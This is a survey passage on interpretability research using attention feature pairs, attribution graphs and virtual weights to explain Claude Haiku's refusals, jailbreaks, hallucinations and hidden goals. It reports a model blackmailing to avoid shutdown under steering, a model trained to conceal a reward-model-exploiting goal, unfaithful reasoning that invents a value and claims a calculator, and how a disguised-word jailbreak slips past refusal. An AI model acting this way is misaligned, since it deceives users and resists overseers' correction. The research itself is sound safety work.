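The path through an MLP layer is linear in a transcoder graph but not in a graph of SAE features, so the edges in an SAE graph may hold only for small changes around one prompt. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because the alternatives they tried built up larger errors from layer to layer.

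The new graphs showed why Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally" when completing the "Aunt Sally" prompt from the previous section. First, heads at "Sally" attended to the "Aunt" before it, through a pairing of the "first name" and "title preceding name" features, and recorded that Sally was an aunt's name. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally", partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of the heads involved, without changing what those heads copied, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

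In a longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue", the "Mary" feature at the attending token interacted with "token after Mary" at "Sue", and "name of aunt/uncle" at the attending token interacted with the same feature at "Sue". The other combinations, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contributed little. Multiplying the total activity at one token by the total activity at the other would give the wrong account, because it would include all four combinations.

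The same pair can have opposite effects in different heads. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes", and if the question says red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found that the pairing of "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of heads that led to "Yes" and lowered those of heads that led to "No", while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. When they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries only, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of this.

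For multiple-choice questions, a "need to answer a multiple-choice question" feature at the end of the prompt interacted positively with a "correct answer" feature on the right option. The constant term in the query also interacted with the "correct answer" feature, so the attention heads involved tend to attend to correct answers even in other contexts. Error nodes prevented the researchers from tracing how the model identified the correct answer.

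The Qwen3-1.7B version mentioned in the previous section replaces the attention layers as well. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built it with learned attention features, as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes. These features have their own queries and keys, so the pairs listed for them explain the replacement's attention and only indirectly explain the original heads' attention.

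### How much of the attention the pairs explain

A readable, top-ranked pair of features may account for only a small part of the attention score. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied query-key interactions without SAEs in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They compared keys that match the query in one respect, such as belonging to the category it specifies, with keys that do not. They used the difference between the two sets to find which directions in the query and key carry that information.

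They tested these directions by swapping the relevant part of two tokens' keys and measuring how much attention moved with it. In small attention heads they trained on an artificial task with two known features, swapping both features moved all of the attention. In Llama 3.1-8B, swapping the part that encodes categories moved some but not all of the attention, for example from a fruit to an animal.

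In another task, the prompt stated which box held each object and then asked where one object was, such as the jam. The heads used both the order of the objects and the identity of the one in question. Swapping either one moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The rest depends on something other than these two features. Researchers have to choose the features beforehand, so this method can measure how much of the attention a suspected pair explains but can't discover an unexpected pair.

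### How stated harmful intent changes answers

In a study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers used QK interactions to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. They wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. In a made-up example, a user says they want to hurt a neighbour's cat, then asks which of two cleaning products is more toxic to cats. The model answered every question correctly without the statements, but only 48.1% with them. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

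The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changed which answer the model treated as true. To check, they added up the strength of the "correct answer" feature over each option. The totals on the right options were lower than before, but in about 93% of cases the right option still had a higher total than the wrong one. If this feature is a good indicator, the information needed for the right answer was usually present.

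The attention heads that normally select the answer often attended to the wrong option. This did not fit the second explanation, that the heads still selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice.

The third was that features related to refusal interfered with those heads. One of these features becomes active in ordinary text when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so the researchers named it "refuse and redirect". It interacted with "harm detection" features, which lowered the attention score. In one of these heads, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of features. The feature's interaction with "correct answer", which might have been expected to be negative, was negligible.

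The usual positive interaction between "need an answer" and "correct answer" was still there. The two options therefore received similar attention, and the wrong one often came out slightly ahead. The researchers then changed the features to see whether the model's answers recovered:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful intent stated | 100% |
| Harmful intent stated | 48.1% |
| "Refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
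| "Refuse and redirect" suppressed only in the queries of some middle-layer heads | 93% |
| "Harm detection" suppressed on the right answer | No consistent recovery |
| "Harm detection" raised on the wrong answer | 81% |

### What the interventions establish

Building a causally tested feature list by steering the active features one at a time would have identified the most effective intervention. Suppressing "refuse and redirect" corrects most of the answers, and for some purposes knowing that would be enough. But the list would not have shown how the feature works, and the obvious guess about "correct answer" would have been wrong.

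The query-only intervention is the best evidence that the feature acts through attention. Suppressing a feature everywhere could change the answer through many mechanisms, but this intervention changed only the queries of some attention heads and worked equally well.

The evidence that "harm detection" is the other half of the pair is weaker. In the invented example above, removing "harm" from the right option would be enough to restore the answer, but suppressing "harm detection" in Claude did not consistently do so. Anthropic suggests that the model may build up its assessment of harm from several features over many layers, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. Raising "harm detection" on the wrong answer also required steering at more layers, and earlier ones, than suppressing "refuse and redirect". The error terms also interacted with "refuse and redirect" in ways the researchers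 had not fully worked out, so the dictionary may be missing part of the other half.

Millions of features form trillions of possible pairs, and many of those pairs will reach 3.4 standard deviations by chance. The figure makes this pair a good candidate, but the main evidence for it comes from the interventions.

Even the 93% recovery may not come entirely from removing the influence of "refuse and redirect", because strong negative steering could also reverse that influence. The effect of a pair is a product, so pushing "refuse and redirect" below zero would multiply a negative strength by a negative weight. The result is positive, and "harm" would then attract attention. In the invented example, setting "refuse" to −2 would raise the scores of A and B to 3 and 10, compared with 1 and 4 when "refuse" is inactive.

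It is also unclear whether the model withholds answers strategically. Its score of 48.1% (62 of 129 questions) is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, whereas a model that reliably recognised the right answer and avoided it would score close to zero. The result fits the researchers' description of muddled attention better than a plan to mislead, although the model might still deliberately withhold answers on some questions and answer others normally.

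The base model, Claude before its training as an assistant, still answered all 129 questions correctly when the user stated harmful intent. Later training therefore produced the behaviour, but it may have done so by reusing existing parts of the model for a new purpose. The researchers also found that a feature for users listing medical symptoms interacted negatively with "refuse and redirect" in the same heads. Claude typically declines to diagnose such users and sends them to a doctor. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and Claude offered a template for a genuine one.

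### What the same heads do on other text

The heads in the harm-pressure study are called "answer selection heads" because of their role in multiple-choice questions. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of these heads across ordinary text, using a tool they introduced in *HeadVis*. None of the examples where the head was most active were multiple-choice questions.

In every case Luger and colleagues examined, the head copied content from the attended token, but the features that directed it there varied. In a sentiment task, for instance, it used a different set of features from the multiple-choice case, and the two sets were never active together. Although these features were nearly perpendicular, the head's key weights turned them into similar keys. The researchers' best guess is that the head's one general function is to find content that the model has marked as relevant and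 is about to repeat. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a few examples and could not state the function precisely enough to test it.

If they are right, "refuse and redirect" may keep the model from repeating harmful content in many settings, and the wrong multiple-choice answers would be a side effect. The symptom and invoice cases are some evidence for this.

Other heads have several unrelated functions. Earlier work had studied one head that helps measure the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words. Even the readable feature pairs for years gave an incomplete rule. They suggested that the head would respond to every year from 1000 to 1999, but in a test prompt it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Luger and colleagues concluded that a head's behaviour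 across all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

A single head may also be too small a unit to analyse. Jermyn and colleagues trained a substitute for an attention layer and found that it usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy when each feature was limited to one head. They took this as moderate evidence that some attention features span several heads. Luger and colleagues suspect the same but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. If such features exist, a list of pairs for one head would give only part of the explanation.

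Luger and colleagues also examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not detect rules that depend on competition between tokens, such as attending to one kind of token only when another is missing. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia had made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so others can now look for such cases.

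One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was especially hard to understand from its tokens. It attended from places to other places that didn't match them. In each of 185 test sentences such as "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", one of the five cities was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to that city more than to any of the other four. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities pointed in somewhat similar directions (average cosine 0.17), but the head's weights turned them into queries and keys that pointed in partly opposite directions (−0.47).

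But in ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added the Zambia feature at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

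## What attribution graphs showed about refusal, jailbreaks, hidden goals and unfaithful reasoning

Much of what researchers have learned about safety-relevant behaviour from relational explanations comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to examine why Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request, admits that it doesn't know something or writes out a false calculation. For each case, they built a graph for one token of the reply, then suppressed or strengthened groups of features in the original model to test what the graph suggested. The study left out how attention patterns form, and newer models have since replaced Haiku, which dates from October 2024.

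### From a specific danger to a refusal

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues built an attribution graph for the word "I", which begins most of Haiku's refusals.

In the graph, the words for the two chemicals activated features for the danger of mixing them. Those features activated others for harmful requests in general, which led to features for refusing and for starting the reply with "I". The danger features also supported a group for warning the user, but features for the assistant's role and for refusal suppressed that group. Suppressing different parts of the graph changed the reply in different ways:

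| Suppressed features | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests in general | Something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human and assistant roles | An immediate warning not to mix the chemicals |

The late warning in the first case probably appeared because the researchers suppressed the danger features only in the prompt, and Haiku's reply mentioned both chemicals again.

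A list of active features would have pointed to the reason for the refusal, because the dictionary contained features for this particular combination of chemicals. The edges also show that the general features depend on the specific ones, and that refusing holds back a warning. Without the edges, the third result would be puzzling, since features for the format of a conversation have no obvious connection with warnings about bleach.

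Lindsey and colleagues found a similar structure beyond this prompt. Using estimates of how features connect across many texts, they traced a general harmful-request feature back to features for specific harms, such as assassination and blackmail. On 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* had reported the same kind of path from specific concepts to refusal in a much smaller model.

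The researchers suggest that Haiku learned about separate harms from ordinary text, and that later training as an assistant connected them to a general category. They note that dictionaries trained only on ordinary text had very few refusal features, but this is fairly weak evidence because a dictionary is unlikely to learn a feature that its training text rarely activates.

The single refusal direction described earlier suggests a simpler account, proposed in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, in which many kinds of harmful request converge on one "should refuse" feature. An experiment in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* supports this for one model. After ablating the refusal circuit, the researchers restored only the activation's coordinate along the refusal direction at layer 15, a single number per token, and recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal score. But the influential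 features in Haiku fell into several loose groups, which suggests something more complicated than one shared feature, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the directions in earlier work represent harm in general more than refusal itself. Someone who only wants to predict a refusal may need no more than that one coordinate, but the graph helps explain why bleach and ammonia trigger a refusal together when neither does alone.

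### A jailbreak whose parts come together too late

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Lindsey and colleagues studied one that disguised the name of a weapon, so that Haiku had to piece the word together. Haiku wrote the word, gave one sentence of instructions and then refused to continue.

When the user asked directly, features for the weapon combined with the word "make" to activate features for making the weapon, which activated the harmful-request features and led to a refusal. When the request was disguised as a puzzle, each part of the puzzle separately made part of the answer more likely, much as in the acronym example from the first section. Nothing in the graph combined the parts into the concept of the weapon, so Haiku wrote the word before features for its meaning could contribute to a refusal.

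Haiku did not refuse right after writing the word. Features for the weapon and for a request for instructions were active, but the features for making the weapon were not. Two features plausibly related to harm were active on the word, but at only about 30% and 10% of their peak strength on the direct request. The "making" features became active after Haiku had restated the task in its own reply. By then it was in the middle of a sentence, and the probability of a refusal was only about 5%. It refused after finishing the sentence.

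To test this account, the researchers activated one of the "making" features on the word itself, at ten times the strength it reached later. The harmful-request features became active, and the probability that Haiku would begin its reply with "I", as it does when it refuses, rose to 85%. Activating a feature for the weapon alone, at up to 50 times its strength, raised the probability of a refusal to only 6%.

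A list of the features active at that word would have included features for both the weapon and the request for instructions, so a reader might have expected a refusal. The graph's edges did not directly show what was missing either, because a standard graph leaves out inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues formed their hypothesis by comparing the graphs for the two versions of the request and checking which features were active. They could have formed the same hypothesis by comparing two lists of active features.

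The graph was also misleading about why the refusal came at the end of the sentence. It showed "new sentence" features promoting "However", the first word of Haiku's refusal. When the researchers removed these features but kept attention fixed, Haiku still refused, starting with "I" instead. When they let attention change as well, Haiku continued with the instructions. The new-sentence features therefore seem to matter mostly because they redirect attention, which this kind of graph cannot show.

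### The same refusal for a different reason

In an April 2025 Anthropic follow-up, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey examined a second disguise, which failed to get past Haiku's refusal. They had planned to use it as a comparison, expecting that it brought Haiku closer to complying.

Contrary to that expectation, the graph contained features for the weapon and for harmful requests but none specifically for making the weapon, and the word "make" had little influence. If the graph was right, replacing "make" with "detect" should not prevent the refusal. Chen and Lindsey made that change, and Haiku still refused, although the request was now harmless. Its reply implied that the user had asked about creating the weapon. Haiku answered the same harmless question helpfully under the first disguise. The second disguise had made refusals more likely, which the researchers then confirmed with ordinary prompts.

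The graph also suggested that the reply mentioned "creating" because Haiku combined the weapon with the need to name something it would refuse to do. Suppressing the features for saying the weapon's name reduced the features for "making" to 1% of their strength, and Haiku instead declined to help identify people or groups. Suppressing the refusal features made it describe the request correctly, as one about detection.

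In this case, edges led to a discovery. The replies to the direct request and the second disguise looked alike, and harmful-request features were active in both, but the weak connection from "make" suggested an experiment that the researchers would otherwise have had little reason to run. The graph did not explain the refusal, however, because most of the input to the harmful-request features came from error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the disguise resembled jailbreaks Haiku had learned to refuse in training, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

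The published text examples for one feature were also misleading. They all seemed to be about making the weapon, but the feature responded even more strongly to a username that merely contained the weapon's name. Anyone relying on those examples would have listed the feature as "making the weapon" and reached the wrong explanation.

### Known names and the default refusal

Models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they confidently state invented facts. The "can't answer" features mentioned earlier counteract this in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found that the usual format of a conversation with the assistant is enough to activate these features. Haiku therefore declines to answer by default, but a familiar name can override this.

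They asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, then asked the same about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and changed one group of features at a time:

| Person | Change to the features | Haiku's most likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Starts to refuse (99.7%) |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at 5× | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | "Chess" (88%) |
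| Jordan | None | "Basketball" (99.9%) |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at 20× | Starts to refuse (54%) |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at 20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

The result in the last row contradicts the graph, in which unknown-name features promote the "can't answer" features. A name as familiar as Jordan's may suppress the "can't answer" features too strongly for the unknown-name features to overcome. But Lindsey and colleagues give the result as an example of a graph that may not match the original model, and they describe such failures as uncommon in the study.

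The default refusal also helps explain a naturally occurring hallucination. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave a famous one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because his name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. Haiku normally responds that it doesn't know of any papers by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. But when the researchers raised the "known answer" features to 15×, it credited him with an invented work called "The Batson Principle".

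Earlier research had found much of this without attribution graphs. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name. Steering with these directions made a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent facts about things it didn't. The graphs also showed that refusal is the default, and that general "known answer" features respond to many different familiar names and link those names to the refusal.

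Some models may not have this default. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They calculated how far each attention head and MLP layer pushed the model towards starting an answer or towards words such as "unsure". The components that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to change the outcome. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

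In Haiku, by contrast, the tendency to decline is present by default, and other features have to remove it. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the questions in the 2026 study were unanswerable for reasons unrelated to name recognition, such as a missing document. Nguyen and colleagues also used the activity of these components to train a small classifier that determines when to abstain. It was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference, without using information about how the components affect one another.

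### A persona that makes the model say it doesn't know

Haiku can also decline to answer questions it can answer correctly. In a vignette that Anthropic published in August 2025, Isaac Kauvar told Haiku to act as a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied, "I don't know! That sounds like a big math problem for grown-ups." It answered correctly when it had no persona or was told to act as a graduate student.

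In the graph, "preschool student" activated features for children of that age, although the prompt did not mention age. These led to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened the "I don't know" features. A feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" contributed too. Kauvar's comparisons suggest that the reply depended on both:

| Persona and question | Child features | Difficulty feature | Reply |
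|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool student, √27 | Active | Active | "I don't know" |
| Graduate student, √27 | Inactive | Active | Answers |
| Preschool student, √25 | Active | Inactive | Answers |

These are the results an AND rule would give. When Kauvar strengthened the difficulty feature on the third prompt, Haiku became more likely to decline, as the rule predicts. He presents the vignette as based on one graph, so it only hints at how personas work in general.

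One feature could still produce a large part of the persona. Kauvar took a feature for text in which a child is speaking, steered it at three times its strength across the prompt and asked Haiku how old it was. Haiku answered "I'm 5 years old!" instead of explaining that it was an AI. That feature may be enough to recognise or induce the persona. Explaining why the child can find the square root of 25 but not of 27 also requires the difficulty feature.

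### Reasoning backwards from the user's answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can be unfaithful, meaning it does not match the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku's reasoning on two similar problems, 5 × √0.64 and 5 × cos(23423), each rounded down to a whole number. In both prompts, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4.

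Haiku wrote 0.8 for both the square root and the cosine. The researchers built a graph for the digit 8 in each reply. For the square root, features for 64 and for taking a square root led to the 8, so the written step matched the computation. For the cosine, which Haiku can't calculate directly, the 8 came from the user's answer, 4, and from the 5 that Haiku would multiply by next. Haiku had divided 4 by 5 to find a value that would lead to that answer.

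In the original model, the probability of an 8 at this point was 67% for the cosine. Suppressing any one of the five groups of features, including those for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, reduced it to 9% or less. The researchers also changed the answer that the user claimed in the prompt. When it was 1, 2 or 3, Haiku wrote 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 for the cosine and agreed with the user. For the square root, Haiku wrote 0.8 and answered 4 whichever answer the user claimed.

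The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct final answer is 3. When the user suggested 3, Haiku reached the right answer from a made-up value, so checking only the final answer would not have revealed the problem.

A feature list would probably include features for 4, 5 and 8 in both cases, because all three digits appear in both conversations. It would also include square-root features for one problem, but these could be active just because the question mentions a square root. The graph's edges show whether the user's 4 contributed to the 8, but not why Haiku used the hint, which probably depends on attention. Changing the hint also revealed the difference between the two cases without access to Haiku's activations, though the researchers could choose that test because they already suspected the hint.

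Without a hint, Haiku gave the cosine as −0.8939 and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, only what looked like a guess. But the graph captures only part of the computation, and a calculation could have happened in the part it missed, so the conclusion that Haiku guessed is less certain than the one about the hint.

Haiku also works backwards when writing rhymes, so working backwards is not in itself a sign of dishonesty. Features for possible rhyming words, such as "rabbit", were already active at the end of a couplet's first line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers activated features for a different word in 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. The cosine example was unfaithful because Haiku chose a number to fit the user's answer but presented it as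 the result of a calculation.

An explanation can also be false when the answer is right and the prompt contains no hint. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had used the parallel paths described in the first section instead. It probably learned to explain addition from written explanations, which need not match the method it learned for doing addition.

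### A model trained to conceal a goal

Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had trained a version of Haiku to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. They first trained Haiku on fictional documents describing odd biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to act on biases it had encountered only in the documents, and it did not reveal its goal when asked.

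Lindsey and colleagues trained a new transcoder on this model and found a feature for the reward-model biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic. Without the conversation format, the same text activated the feature in only one case, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases. They had expected it to be active only when a bias was relevant.

A feature list would have revealed this result, arguably the most important in the case. But the feature is active in every conversation, so its presence on a list does not show which replies it affects or how.

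The graphs give more detail. After one short poem, the model added a second poem about the task, which was one of the biases it had not been trained to act on. The bias features had combined with poetry features to activate others for adding a closing note. After a list of law schools, the bias features combined with law-related features, and the model urged the user to call the emergency services or to vote. Suppressing the bias features reduced these additions:

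| Addition to the reply | Normal | Bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Second poem | 48% | 12% |
| Advice to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| Encouragement to vote | 56% | 0% |

The model's bias toward chocolate worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed, but ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, had stronger paths to that answer. Training had rewarded this bias directly, and the model seems to have learned a habit that partly bypasses the hidden goal. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer from chocolate to vegetables. Monitoring only the bias features could not have distinguished the habit from the goal, and removing them might not remove the habit in every recipe.

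However, the researchers had the advantage of knowing what the goal was. The transcoder's training text also included the fictional documents that described it, so a feature for the biases was likely to appear. A goal that the model acquired without such documents might not have a feature that is as easy to label. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether their method can find subtler goals.

### From hand-picked prompts to an audit

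All these cases come from one main model, and mostly from a few prompts that the researchers chose. The published examples come only from the quarter or so of prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight. The researchers present them as proof that a mechanism exists in particular cases and make no claim about how common it is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated one of the study's cases with neurons instead of learned features and got similar results, so at least that finding doesn't depend on using learned features.

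The selection matters most for auditing, where researchers may not know what they are looking for. Lindsey and colleagues say they had a clear guess about the unfaithful reasoning before they examined it. They also think their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and they say that finding no problem in a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

Length is another obstacle. The researchers had not applied the method to prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, and each graph explains only one token of the reply. That works for a refusal that begins with "I", but worrying reasoning may run for several paragraphs without a single decisive word. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how models respond to people expressing suicidal thoughts, builds graphs for several words of a reply and merges them. It ranks each feature by its average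 importance over those words, which favours features that matter throughout the reply. The merged graph covers more of the reply than a graph of one token, but averaging the edges can hide a connection that matters at only one point.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that holds across jailbreaks. They compared graphs for 30 pairs of harmless and jailbreak prompts in Llama-2-7B, an old open model, and measured how much the strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changed in the jailbreak's. This change had a correlation of 0.46 with whether the attack succeeded, while counts of suppressed and newly active features correlated only weakly with success.

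If confirmed, this would be useful evidence for explaining behaviour through relations between features rather than lists of them, but only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. The two prompts in a pair could also differ in subject. For example, the harmless prompt in one pair asked about photosynthesis, while the other told the model to ignore its training. Some of the change in the paths may therefore reflect the topic rather than the attack.

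Wagle and colleagues also removed the top three features in each of the four successful attacks, and all four still worked. They concluded that the vulnerability is spread over many paths. But their transcoders had only 4,096 features each, so they may have lacked the features that made the attacks work.

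## Reading a feature by what it connects to across all prompts

An attribution graph explains one token of one reply. To find out what a feature does in general, researchers can use the model's weights to calculate how strongly it feeds into every other feature, regardless of the prompt. The calculation is simple, but it links almost every pair of features, and some of the strongest links never affect the output.

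### Virtual weights

Researchers call the strength of such a link a virtual weight. Suppose a transcoder feature s writes the vector dₛ,ₘ at layer m, and a later feature t responds to the direction eₜ. The virtual weight from s to t is

V(s→t) = (Σₘ dₛ,ₘ) · eₜ

where the sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads the residual stream. On a token where s has strength aₛ, it adds aₛ × V(s→t) to t's input. An edge in an attribution graph also includes whatever attention heads carry from s to t. That amount depends on where the heads attend, which changes from prompt to prompt, so the virtual weight leaves it out.

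Ameisen and colleagues used virtual weights to extend their account of addition beyond 36 + 59. They looked only at the 2,931 features in their 18-layer model that were active on two-digit sums, and most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed features for saying a number that ends in 5.

Without such a restriction, the connections were much harder to understand. One feature made the 18-layer model more likely to name a game, but many of the features with the largest virtual weights to or from that feature had no clear relation to games.

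### Why a large weight can go unused

Superposition is the likely cause. In the small network described in the first section, five features share two dimensions. If their directions are evenly spaced, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while features further apart have a dot product of −0.81. The network only has to reproduce each feature, so the ideal weight between two different features is zero. The nonzero values arise because five directions can't all be at right angles to each other in a plane.

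In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these unwanted connections interference weights. They trained two small networks on the same task from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In language models, useful and interference weights overlap in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate them.

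A large weight has no effect if its two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together in text outside that sample. A graph for a single prompt avoids most of the problem because it contains only active features, and Olah and colleagues write that this was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

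### Weighting by co-activation

To find the connections that matter across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues combined each virtual weight with a measure of how often its two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[aₛaₜ] ÷ E[aₜ]

E means the average over a large sample of tokens. The factor that multiplies V is the average strength of s, weighting each token by the strength of t. A connection therefore gets a high score if s is usually strong where t is strong.

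In the following invented example, s is a "chemistry" feature that has strength 4 whenever it is active. Each later feature is active on ten tokens, always at strength 2.

| Later feature | Virtual weight | Tokens shared with "chemistry" | Weighted average of "chemistry" | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory safety | 0.5 | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Football | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Element names | 0.05 | 10 | 4 | 0.2 |
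| Cookery | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Small talk | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Football" has the largest positive weight but correctly drops out. When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the game feature's connections in this way, many unrelated ones disappeared, while the connections to another game-naming feature and to an ultimate frisbee feature stayed near the top.

The table also illustrates two weaknesses that the researchers acknowledge. "Element names" always occurs with "chemistry", so it scores as high as "cookery" even though its weight is a tenth of the size. In the 18-layer model, many extremely small weights had high TWERA scores. TWERA is therefore partly a measure of association, like the co-occurrence scores described earlier, though it has a direction and is zero when the weights don't connect the features.

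The second weakness is that the score can miss suppression. "Chemistry" may keep "small talk" inactive, but because the two never occur together, their connection gets the same score as the meaningless one to "football". This is a serious gap for safety work. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, answers questions about well-known people because their names suppress its "can't answer" features.

### Two features for "green"

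Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it directly promotes. This evidence can be misleading, even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues, using only text examples, thought a feature for "6 + 9" represented any sum ending in 5 because of what came next in the examples.

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested whether ranking a feature's downstream connections by TWERA could help interpret it. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". The features were in similar middle layers, were active on the same prompt token, promoted similar output tokens and had similar top examples, mostly from computer code. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it.

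The feature that controlled the answer fed features for naming colours in various languages, including one for saying "green". The other fed features for hex codes, which specify colours as strings of digits and letters. This suggested that the second feature should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed that feature, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

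The hex test is good evidence for the new label because the connections led to a prediction about a different prompt. Without those connections, a researcher might have concluded that the second feature had no effect on anything.

To see whether the connections help more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked alike by the usual descriptions, but only one of them changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. In one group, three features all seemed related to blue, but only one affected the answer when the model was asked the colour of a sapphire. The connections suggested that this feature was about naming blue, while the other two were about red, green and blue as a set and about colour in general.

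Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one that mattered. The researchers scored each ranking as

normalised rank = (position of the right feature − 1) ÷ (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given to Opus 4.7 | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
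| Top examples and output tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than output tokens did, but the gain is modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.457 puts the right feature at position 2.8 on average, and 0.355 puts it at 2.4. The sample is also only ten groups. If the right feature in one group had moved from last place to first, the average would have improved by about 0.1, which is as large as the difference between the top and bottom rows. The researchers repeated each ranking with the features in different orders, which reduces the effect of order but does not add any groups.

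The researchers also deliberately chose groups of features that the usual descriptions could not distinguish. The connections might add less for ordinary features, whose examples already suggest the right label.

### Discussing desperation and acting on it

The same researchers applied the method to a staged blackmail scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation and wanted to know which ones, if strengthened, would make the model blackmail the person to avoid being shut down.

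The candidate features had similar top examples and output tokens. Only one had downstream connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Haiku resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened that one feature, but not when they strengthened any of the others.

The distinction is valuable to an auditor because a feature that activates whenever a user mentions a desperate character would produce constant false alarms. But the result comes from a single scenario, and the researchers inferred the difference between acting on desperation and describing a willingness to act from their interpretation of the downstream features. Like other steering results, it is not evidence that desperation drives the model's ordinary behaviour.

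This work produces a better-labelled list of features. An auditor could use the edges once to choose the one desperation feature, then monitor it without looking at any edges.

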